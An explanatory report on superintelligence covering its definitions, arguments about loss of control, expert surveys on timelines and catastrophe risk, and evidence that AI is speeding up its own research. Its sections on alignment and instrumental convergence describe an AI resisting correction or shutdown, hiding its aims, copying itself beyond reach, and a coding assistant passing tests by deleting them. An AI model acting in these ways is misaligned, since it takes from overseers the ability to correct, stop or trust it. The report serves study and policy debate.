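# Superintelligence in current debate and what policy can do before forecasts agree

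## What superintelligence means and why it became a policy question

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built such a system, but AI companies include it in their plans and governments have begun to prepare for it. Researchers disagree about when it might arrive and how dangerous it would be.

The idea comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had been a statistician on Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) imagined a machine that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this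 an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Most of the present worry is about whether people could keep such a machine under control. Good nevertheless opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one early.

The usual modern definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The definition requires breadth as well as a large margin, so a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, and neither would a system that proved theorems beyond any mathematician but could not plan a building project. It does not require wisdom or good intentions. In an earlier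 paper, *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower bar than superintelligence, means AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. Definitions vary among companies and forecasters, but they usually rank superintelligence above AGI. OpenAI's 2023 post *Governance of superintelligence* places it well above.

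Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI" instead. *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) describes a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It would have no body, but it could use a computer and the internet as a remote worker would, and operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. It could carry out tasks lasting days or weeks without supervision. Millions of copies could run at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed, and Amodei summarized the result as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

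This definition overlaps with the other two. A single copy is somewhat better than the best people, which may fall short of Bostrom's "greatly exceeds", but millions of copies working together at that speed could outperform any human institution. Someone who expects powerful AI in two years and someone who expects superintelligence in twenty may therefore agree about the technology. The US government uses "Super Intelligence" differently. An executive order of September 2026, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, made it the official name for AI in general.

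### Frontier models, alignment and control

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was one in the first half of 2026, but a model of the same ability released some years later would not be. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity.

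Recursive self-improvement means AI building more capable AI, and it is full when no human takes part. A partial form already exists. In January 2026, Amodei reported in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI was writing much of the code at Anthropic, which sped up work on the next generation of models. He thought one generation might build the next on its own within one or two years.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. For example, a coding assistant told to make a program pass its tests could satisfy the instruction by deleting the tests that fail, even though the programmer wanted the program fixed.

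Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, for instance because it copied itself to computers beyond their reach before they switched it off. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, use a broader definition, under which control is lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. They also distinguish active loss of control, in which the system works around or against human oversight, from passive loss of control, which requires no misbehaviour. In the passive kind, people delegate important decisions to AI, under competitive pressure or out of trust, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. A bank would be heading towards passive loss of control if it let AI run its lending and years later had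 no staff who understood the loans.

Uuk and colleagues note that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but people may also keep control of a misaligned one if their safeguards are good enough. Developers can therefore work on both the system's aims and the safeguards around it.

### Why a superintelligent system might resist correction

Bostrom's 2012 paper contains the standard argument for concern. It begins with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If intelligence is skill at finding means, that skill can serve any end, so an intelligent mind need not have good aims. Bostrom's deliberately odd examples are a mind whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and one whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. The thesis concerns whether such minds are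 possible, not how likely developers are to produce them, though Bostrom does think it easier to build an AI with a simple goal than one with human-like values.

Bostrom argues that minds with very different goals would tend to share some intermediate aims, a pattern he calls instrumental convergence. An agent whose goal reaches into the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to keep existing even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has a reason to keep the goal itself, because a later version with another goal would stop working towards the present one. People correct an AI system by changing its goals or switching it off, and such an agent has a reason to prevent both. People can overrule a weak system that resists. They may fail against one that plans better than they do and can hide its aims until they are no longer able to act,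 and they may get no second attempt.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, explains the worry more simply with what he calls the gorilla problem, quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*. The ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to humans, and gorillas' prospects now depend on what that more intelligent species decides to do.

The argument for instrumental convergence allows exceptions. Bostrom himself lists cases in which an agent would rewrite its own goals, for example to win the trust of partners who can inspect them. Amodei objects more broadly in *The Adolescence of Technology* that pessimists mistake a conceptual argument for proof, and that they assume a system will relentlessly pursue one coherent goal. He argues that models trained on human writing pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations. He still sees a serious risk, whether or not instrumental convergence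 holds, because he expects models to develop strange behaviours for many reasons and some of those behaviours to be both persistent and destructive.

Experiments provide some evidence for this debate, but it is limited. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies on eight properties that would make loss of control more likely, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate without help. They rated six of the eight "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, not a probability. The two available studies on autonomous replication had conflicting results. The evidence on balance counted against situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. No study scored highly on whether its findings would carry over from an artificial test to real use.

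This modest verdict is more credible because Uuk and Koivula both work at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI. But it is partly out of date, because the studies covered systems available up to mid-2025, and weak evidence about those systems does not limit what stronger ones might do.

### Ability in the laboratory and power in the world

The main reply to the argument for concern accepts that AI may become extremely capable but denies that capability amounts to power. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They call "intelligence" and "superintelligence" slippery concepts and propose to split them into capability (what a system can do) and power (its ability to change the world around it) (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). For example, a model may excel at every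 test and still have no bank account or authority to sign a contract until somebody grants them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and a growing share of human jobs to consist of directing and supervising AI.

That September, Narayanan and Kapoor restated the thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that many causal steps separate a gain in capability from an effect on society, and that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish says one of their diagrams shows the central disagreement. People who fear superintelligence treat a more capable model as more powerful almost by definition, so they concentrate on keeping the model under control. Narayanan and Kapoor look for safety in the institutions, incentives and rules that determine how much power a model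 gets.

Amodei concedes much of this. He agrees that experiments on living cells can't be hurried, some data do not exist, chaotic systems stay unpredictable, and laws and habits slow the spread of new things. But he disagrees about how long these limits will last, because he expects intelligence to find ways around many of them eventually. He answers the objection that software has no body by saying that it could take over existing robots, and that people already get much done through others they never meet.

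Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest against the scenario in which a system escapes a laboratory and dominates the world within days. It is weaker against passive loss of control, because there people hand over power themselves, one decision at a time. dkalish points to profit and the race between the United States and China as pressures that push AI past the obstacles to its use. Researchers can measure how fast organisations give up authority to AI, and governments can influence it. If capability turns into power almost by itself, the time to intervene is while companies are building a model, but if it does not, rules on use may be enough.

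### From philosophy to company and government planning

For decades, superintelligence was a subject for philosophers and a few computer scientists. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn made an early attempt to draw policy from it in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), a paper they began circulating in 2016. In the 2020 version they still called the prospect speculative, and they set out considerations that long-term AI policy should weigh more heavily because superintelligence might be developed.

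The public debate grew quickly in the spring of 2023, soon after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. In a March open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, signed it, as did Russell and Elon Musk. The leading laboratories did not pause. On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement included no particular measure, which made it easier to sign, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it.

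OpenAI had gone into more detail eight days earlier in its post on governing superintelligence. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three of the company's founders, wrote that it was conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They wanted the leading developers to coordinate, either through a joint project set up by major governments or by agreeing to a yearly limit on how fast frontier capability could grow. They also expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. This international authority would oversee any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies could adopt some of these measures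 voluntarily at first, and individual countries could follow.

OpenAI set two limits on the plan. It said companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below the threshold without licences or audits. It also said governments should not try to stop superintelligence altogether, because the benefits were too large and a ban would require something like a global surveillance regime, which might fail anyway. OpenAI gave no figure for the threshold and did not explain how rival states would come to accept inspections, and it described the safety of superintelligence as an unsolved research question.

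Governments took up the subject that autumn. The countries at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned a series of scientific reports. For the latest, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated an adviser. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names loss of control as one of four systemic risks that companies must assess. In 2025, campaigners went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence. OpenAI has kept some of its 2023 caution. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when the company will have to work with governments and competitors to solve serious safety problems before it proceeds.

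### Slow rules and uncertain forecasts

Legislation has moved more slowly than AI. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Amodei says that in four years, models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

Forecasters also disagree about timing. In January 2026 Amodei thought powerful AI might be one or two years away but could take considerably longer. Others expect it to take decades, and some doubt anyone will ever build it. A law that takes four years to write would come too late if the shortest of these timelines is right, and would regulate machines its drafters could hardly picture if the longest is.

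Rules written early can focus on the wrong things. Amodei saw this at his own company, Anthropic, which has a voluntary safety framework called the Responsible Scaling Policy. He found that fixed lists of requirements for future models often work badly, because unimportant items can take up 95% of the compliance effort while some of the largest risks are left out. Such mistakes are harder to fix in a statute than in a company's own policy. Amodei used this reasoning in earlier years to defend lighter transparency laws, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in how heavily governments regulate it. By June 2026, he had concluded that the risks were clear enough for binding rules.

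Delay also carries risks. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too soon, but may leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

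There may never be conclusive data on loss of control. Uuk and colleagues point out that researchers cannot responsibly test the most dangerous abilities under realistic conditions, and by the time a careful assessment appears, the models it covers are no longer the most capable. They recommend steady investment in better evaluations and caution regulators against diverting resources from risks with firmer evidence.

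## What expert surveys say about timing and risk

The typical expert in recent surveys expects AI to match people at nearly all intellectual work in the 2040s or 2050s, and puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 5% to 10%. Staff at the leading AI companies tend to expect faster progress, and several give higher odds of disaster. A small change in a question's wording can move the answer by decades, and AI has already advanced faster than many of the experts' short-range forecasts predicted.

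### Surveys before 2025

Bostrom and another philosopher, Vincent Müller, ran an early survey in 2012 and 2013. They received 170 replies from four groups, including people at AGI conferences and the most-cited authors in AI. They asked when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave this a 50% chance by some point between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. They also asked about superintelligence, which later surveys have seldom done. Respondents expected it within about thirty years of the first human-level machine, and gave roughly a one-in-three chance that the outcome would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

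The Berkeley research group AI Impacts has since run a much larger survey four times. For the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and several colleagues collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their definition was stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, the combined forecast was a 10% chance of this by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, provided that nothing disrupted scientific work.

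AI Impacts conducted its fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. The survey put the 50% date at 2042, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). In 2016 the date had been 2061, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 between 2016 and 2024.

Some respondents were instead asked when machines could fully automate every occupation. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job, since jobs consist of tasks. Yet the 50% date for occupations was 2098, 56 years after the date for tasks. Portfolio adds that the researchers who ran the survey can't fully explain the gap. It also appeared in earlier rounds, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of one sample. Quoting only one of the dates leaves out half of what respondents said.

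Even a single date has to be calculated from the survey answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, for example 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. Analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement.

The sample also has gaps. AI Impacts sent the 2024 survey to 19,874 addresses and about 10% of the recipients replied, leaving 1,580 people after it removed those invited by mistake. It found recipients through papers at six academic venues where the frontier companies now publish less, so their staff are probably under-represented. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises another possible bias in expert surveys generally, which is that people who are optimistic about a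 field's potential are more likely to work in it.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. The institute asks the same people new questions roughly every month and plans to continue for three years, so it can track how their views change and score their predictions once the outcomes are known.

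*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult: highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at frontier companies and policy specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute compares them with members of the public and with "superforecasters", people who were exceptionally accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The second wave drew 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, according to the Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). Research staff at think tanks were the largest expert group, with 97 people, while 57 came from industry. Narayanan, who doubts that "superintelligence" is a useful concept, co-wrote the paper, so the project is not the work of one camp.

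In the first three waves, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. The median expert also gave a 60% chance that, by 2040, AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems chosen by the Clay Mathematics Institute in 2000. Experts differed widely on this question, with a quarter giving more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. Across all questions, Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty.

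The first release of the paper also misreported a survey question. The Institute had described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid one, AI could do years of research in days. The paper reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, and used the figure as evidence that experts reject the timelines of AI company leaders, who had predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. But the Institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match, not how likely each scenario was.

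The share of panellists an expert expects to choose a scenario is different from the probability the expert gives that scenario. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, because people read such descriptions differently. That expert would answer 20% while giving rapid progress no chance. Another expert might also answer 20% because they give rapid progress a 20% chance and expect the whole panel to recognise it if it came. The average of such answers can't be converted into a probability without knowing how each person reasoned. After readers pointed this out, the Forecasting Research Institute changed its text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Comments under the Institute's *Introducing LEAP* record the correction and credit a blogger called titotal with a full explanation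 of the error.

### When the panel expects AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI in its eighth survey wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote in the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the threshold as "top human performance", which is higher than the 90th percentile.

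Panellists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year this would happen if it did. The median answers were 80% and 2050 among experts, and 80% and 2047 among superforecasters.

The 2050 figure is conditional on AGI arriving this century. Multiplying the two medians gives only a 40% chance by 2050, and the overall chance does not reach 50% until the late 2050s. This is approximate because medians from separate questions may not combine exactly, but the panel appears somewhat more cautious than the headline date suggests.

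The experts also gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, again assuming that AGI comes before 2100. That range reflects a typical expert's own uncertainty but not the disagreement between experts, which adds about as much uncertainty again across LEAP's questions as a whole.

Researchers give much earlier dates when the definition is looser. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said such a system already exists and another 24.3% expected it within two years. They were more divided about superintelligence. 5.9% thought it was already here, 20.6% expected it in six to ten years and 12.7% in more than 25. The sample is small, and "a wide range of tasks"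 is a much less demanding standard than "every non-physical occupation".

### Forecasts that events have overtaken

LEAP's short-range questions test its experts' accuracy, and the experts have mostly predicted slower progress in AI capability than has occurred. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Institute concedes in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader replied that the test had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five, but the experts have also underestimated progress on larger tests.

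In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the panel, compares many such forecasts with the results. The median LEAP expert had expected AI to reach 75% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-style mathematics problems, by 2030. Todd reports that it reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

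The forecasts missed by the most on famous open problems. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a Millennium Prize-type mathematical problem until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. If the solution is correct, it also settles LEAP's question about 2040, fourteen years before the deadline. A single event would not refute the probabilities below 30% that a quarter of experts gave, but it would be a reason to give those experts' later forecasts less weight.

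Todd finds that AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Advances they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen. He is not a neutral judge, because he had argued in early 2025 for taking short timelines seriously, but he also scores his own forecasts and finds that most of the errors underestimated the pace of progress. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. This matters for forecasting AGI because a system can excel at tests long before it outperforms good professionals in every occupation. The record is a reason to think 2050 is more likely too late than too early, but it does not supply a better date.

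The experts have revised their views only a little. In 2025 and again in 2026, the Institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89.

### The risk of catastrophe

The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, was about harm. The Forecasting Research Institute counted an event as a global catastrophe if it killed over a tenth of the world's population within five years. It asked how likely AI was to cause one if progress up to 2030 is slow, with AI remaining a capable assistant, and how likely if progress is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports these conditional answers. Its *Automating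 Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the answers without any assumption, beside the median forecast of four frontier AI models on a similar question in September.

| Chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Median expert, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Median expert, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
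| Four AI models, no assumption | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The Institute's summary says that risk increases fivefold if progress is rapid rather than slow. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. It doesn't follow that slowing AI down would cut the risk by the same factor, because a world with rapid progress may also have fiercer competition or weaker regulation, and the experts' answers include those effects.

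Risk estimates depend at least as much on how much harm a survey counts as a catastrophe as on the scenario it describes. When the Institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, the median expert gave a 62% chance by 2050, superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland defined a catastrophe as at least a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm. According to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), their 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to end in catastrophe without further action. A large cyberattack could meet that definition without killing anybody, so "catastrophe" in their survey covers much milder events than it does in the table.

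AI Impacts asks about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, an outcome more extreme than LEAP's in one way and broader in another. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance, and Grace and colleagues attribute the range to differences in how they asked. By the 2024 survey, the median answer to the general version of the question had risen from 5% to 10%. The mean was 18% because a minority gave very high figures. LEAP's question would not count a permanent loss of power that left most people alive, as in passive loss of control, which may explain part of the gap between the two surveys.

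Portfolio reports that when other researchers asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, only 3% mentioned existential risk. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, since someone can believe in a 10% chance of disaster and still worry more about disinformation this year. A survey about extinction is therefore a poor guide to its respondents' priorities.

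Experts in the LEAP survey also forecast when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Institute did not count this as a restriction on initial release because both models were already out, so the question remained open.

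The tenth wave, in June and July, covered benefits. If progress is rapid, the median expert expects US life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100, compared with 85 if it is slow. Rapid progress would also have advanced economies growing by 5% a year in 2050, by the same expert's forecast, up from about 2% over the past two decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert gives growth of 10% or more only a one-in-ten chance. Most of the panel therefore does not expect a sudden economic transformation, even from AI that surpasses the best humans. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that advances in capability affect society slowly.

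### Estimates from inside the companies

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote that the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade was above 10%. His post followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a colleague who accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, notes that Hubinger considered current risks low and that his estimate referred to a future without proper safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes the estimate correctly in its text, but a summary at the top shortens the period to "this decade", which ends several years sooner.

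Hubinger's figure is at least five times the LEAP median for 2050, even though it covers a worse outcome and a shorter period. Others who have worked at AI companies give estimates as high or higher. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the risk of extinction at 10% or more and calls that absurdly high. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the risk to a coin toss. Both spoke in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that warns about AI risk. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found its interviewees through personal contacts, that safety staff are over-represented, and that Palisade says the sample is not representative.

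Some forecasters think the risk is close to zero. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI to work through their differences. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. These estimates are so far apart that a median across both groups would represent almost nobody's view.

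Company staff may give higher estimates because they know more. They see models before release and watch AI take over parts of their own work, and their expectations of progress have recently been more accurate than the panel's. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of Anthropic staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. But people who believe that AI will soon change everything are also more likely to join such a company, and their employer gains if the public thinks its product is powerful. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that viewers should be suspicious of her because the laboratory pays her.

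LEAP finds only small differences between its industry experts and the rest. This is weak evidence about frontier laboratories, because "industry" covers far more than three or four companies. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth in AI ability than those at frontier laboratories.

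### How far anyone can check a forecast of extinction

Nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of extinction, and survival does not refute a forecast that gave extinction a low probability. Suppose one forecaster sees a 10% chance of extinction over the next decade and another sees 0.1%. If the decade passes safely, the first had given that outcome 90% and the second 99.9%. An observer who trusted them equally at the start should now favour the second by only about 53 to 47, even though their estimates of the risk differed a hundredfold.

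In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on threats to humanity, and it has since scored 38 questions that came due by mid-2025. The Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well, so their accuracy so far gives no reason to prefer either group's view of extinction risk. More questions come due in 2030. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* says the organisers hope to learn then whether people who predict well over five to eight years differ from the rest in their views on long-run risk.

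Forecasts from AI models are also relevant, since the best models matched superforecasters on the Institute's benchmark in July 2026. Their estimates of the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 range from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But a benchmark can only score questions that have an answer, so a good score does not show that a model can judge an event without precedent. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of deep learning, sees the same limit in human forecasts. In an interview quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he called a 10% risk of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate it.

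Forecasts of smaller events are easier to check. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 and, if one occurs, a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. That implies roughly a 31% chance by 2035. Checking these forecasts will help show whether forecasters understand accidents, cyberattacks and misuse. It will be less useful for judging forecasts about a superintelligent system that resists correction, because such a system might cause no visible harm until people could no longer stop it.

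## Evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development

Most forecasts that put superintelligence only a few years away assume that AI will take over the research that produces better AI. A company that relies on people for research can go faster only by recruiting more of them, which is slow. If AI does the research, the company can run as many copies of a model as its computers allow, and each improved model could help build the next one sooner. By late 2026 there was fairly good evidence that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but it is much less clear whether the speed-up will keep growing.

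### The feedback loop and its limits

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) can form a feedback loop in which each generation of models arrives sooner than the last. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* points out that each round also leaves people less time to check that a new model is safe before it helps build the next.

Suppose the first generation takes twelve months to develop and each new model speeds up the work by 50%. The next three generations take about 8, 5.3 and 3.6 months, and the total never exceeds 36 months, however many generations follow. This is the arithmetic behind Good's "intelligence explosion", and it assumes that improvements do not get harder to find. If each generation also needed 50% more work than the last, the two effects would cancel out and every generation would take twelve months.

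Computing power could limit the loop, because researchers need computers to find out which of their ideas work. In Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the economics of this appear in a formula that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed. The rate of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

where the labour can be human or AI. On this formula, a company that wants to double its rate of progress with the same computers needs about 3.5 times as much labour. If it also doubles its computing power, twice the labour is enough.

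Some ideas also bring large gains only in large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers: a design that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient might make a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Computing power was growing fast while past software progress was made, so part of that progress may have depended on the growth, and AI researchers with a fixed stock of computers could not repeat that part. Davidson expects the effect to be small because he guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, too short a time for computing power to grow much.

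Experiment time is a separate limit. A large training run can take months, and researchers often need its result before choosing the next step. If every generation in the example above included a three-month run that nobody could shorten, the gaps would shrink from twelve months to nine and then seven, but never below three.

The last limit is research judgement, the ability to choose which ideas to test. An AI that writes flawless code in minutes will still waste a company's computing time if it tests poor ideas. Judgement also applies to the choice of training data, not only to model design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han compared training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. They report that better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, while better model designs made it 3.7 times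 as efficient. Their largest training runs were tiny compared with those at the leading companies, so the ratio may differ there.

### Perplexity and OpenAI's loss record

Companies build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text. Later training, much of it reinforcement learning, rewards the model for things like solving a problem or writing a program that runs.

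Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. If a model gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N]

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are about 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average is 1.39, and the exponential of that is 4. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Researchers usually plot the average, 1.39, and call it log-perplexity or loss.

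Companies had rarely shared loss figures for their best models. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, partly to propose perplexity as a measure for setting common limits on AI. The test text is a sample of OpenAI's code that the company keeps out of training. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and the latest models are below 0.8.

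Large changes in ability came within this seemingly narrow range of loss. Pachocki writes that a model with a loss of about 0.76 solved one open mathematical problem after another once OpenAI began using it. Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, and Pachocki expects more surprises between 0.70 and 0.68.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed the record two days later. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plots the models by release date and fits two straight lines. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown instead.

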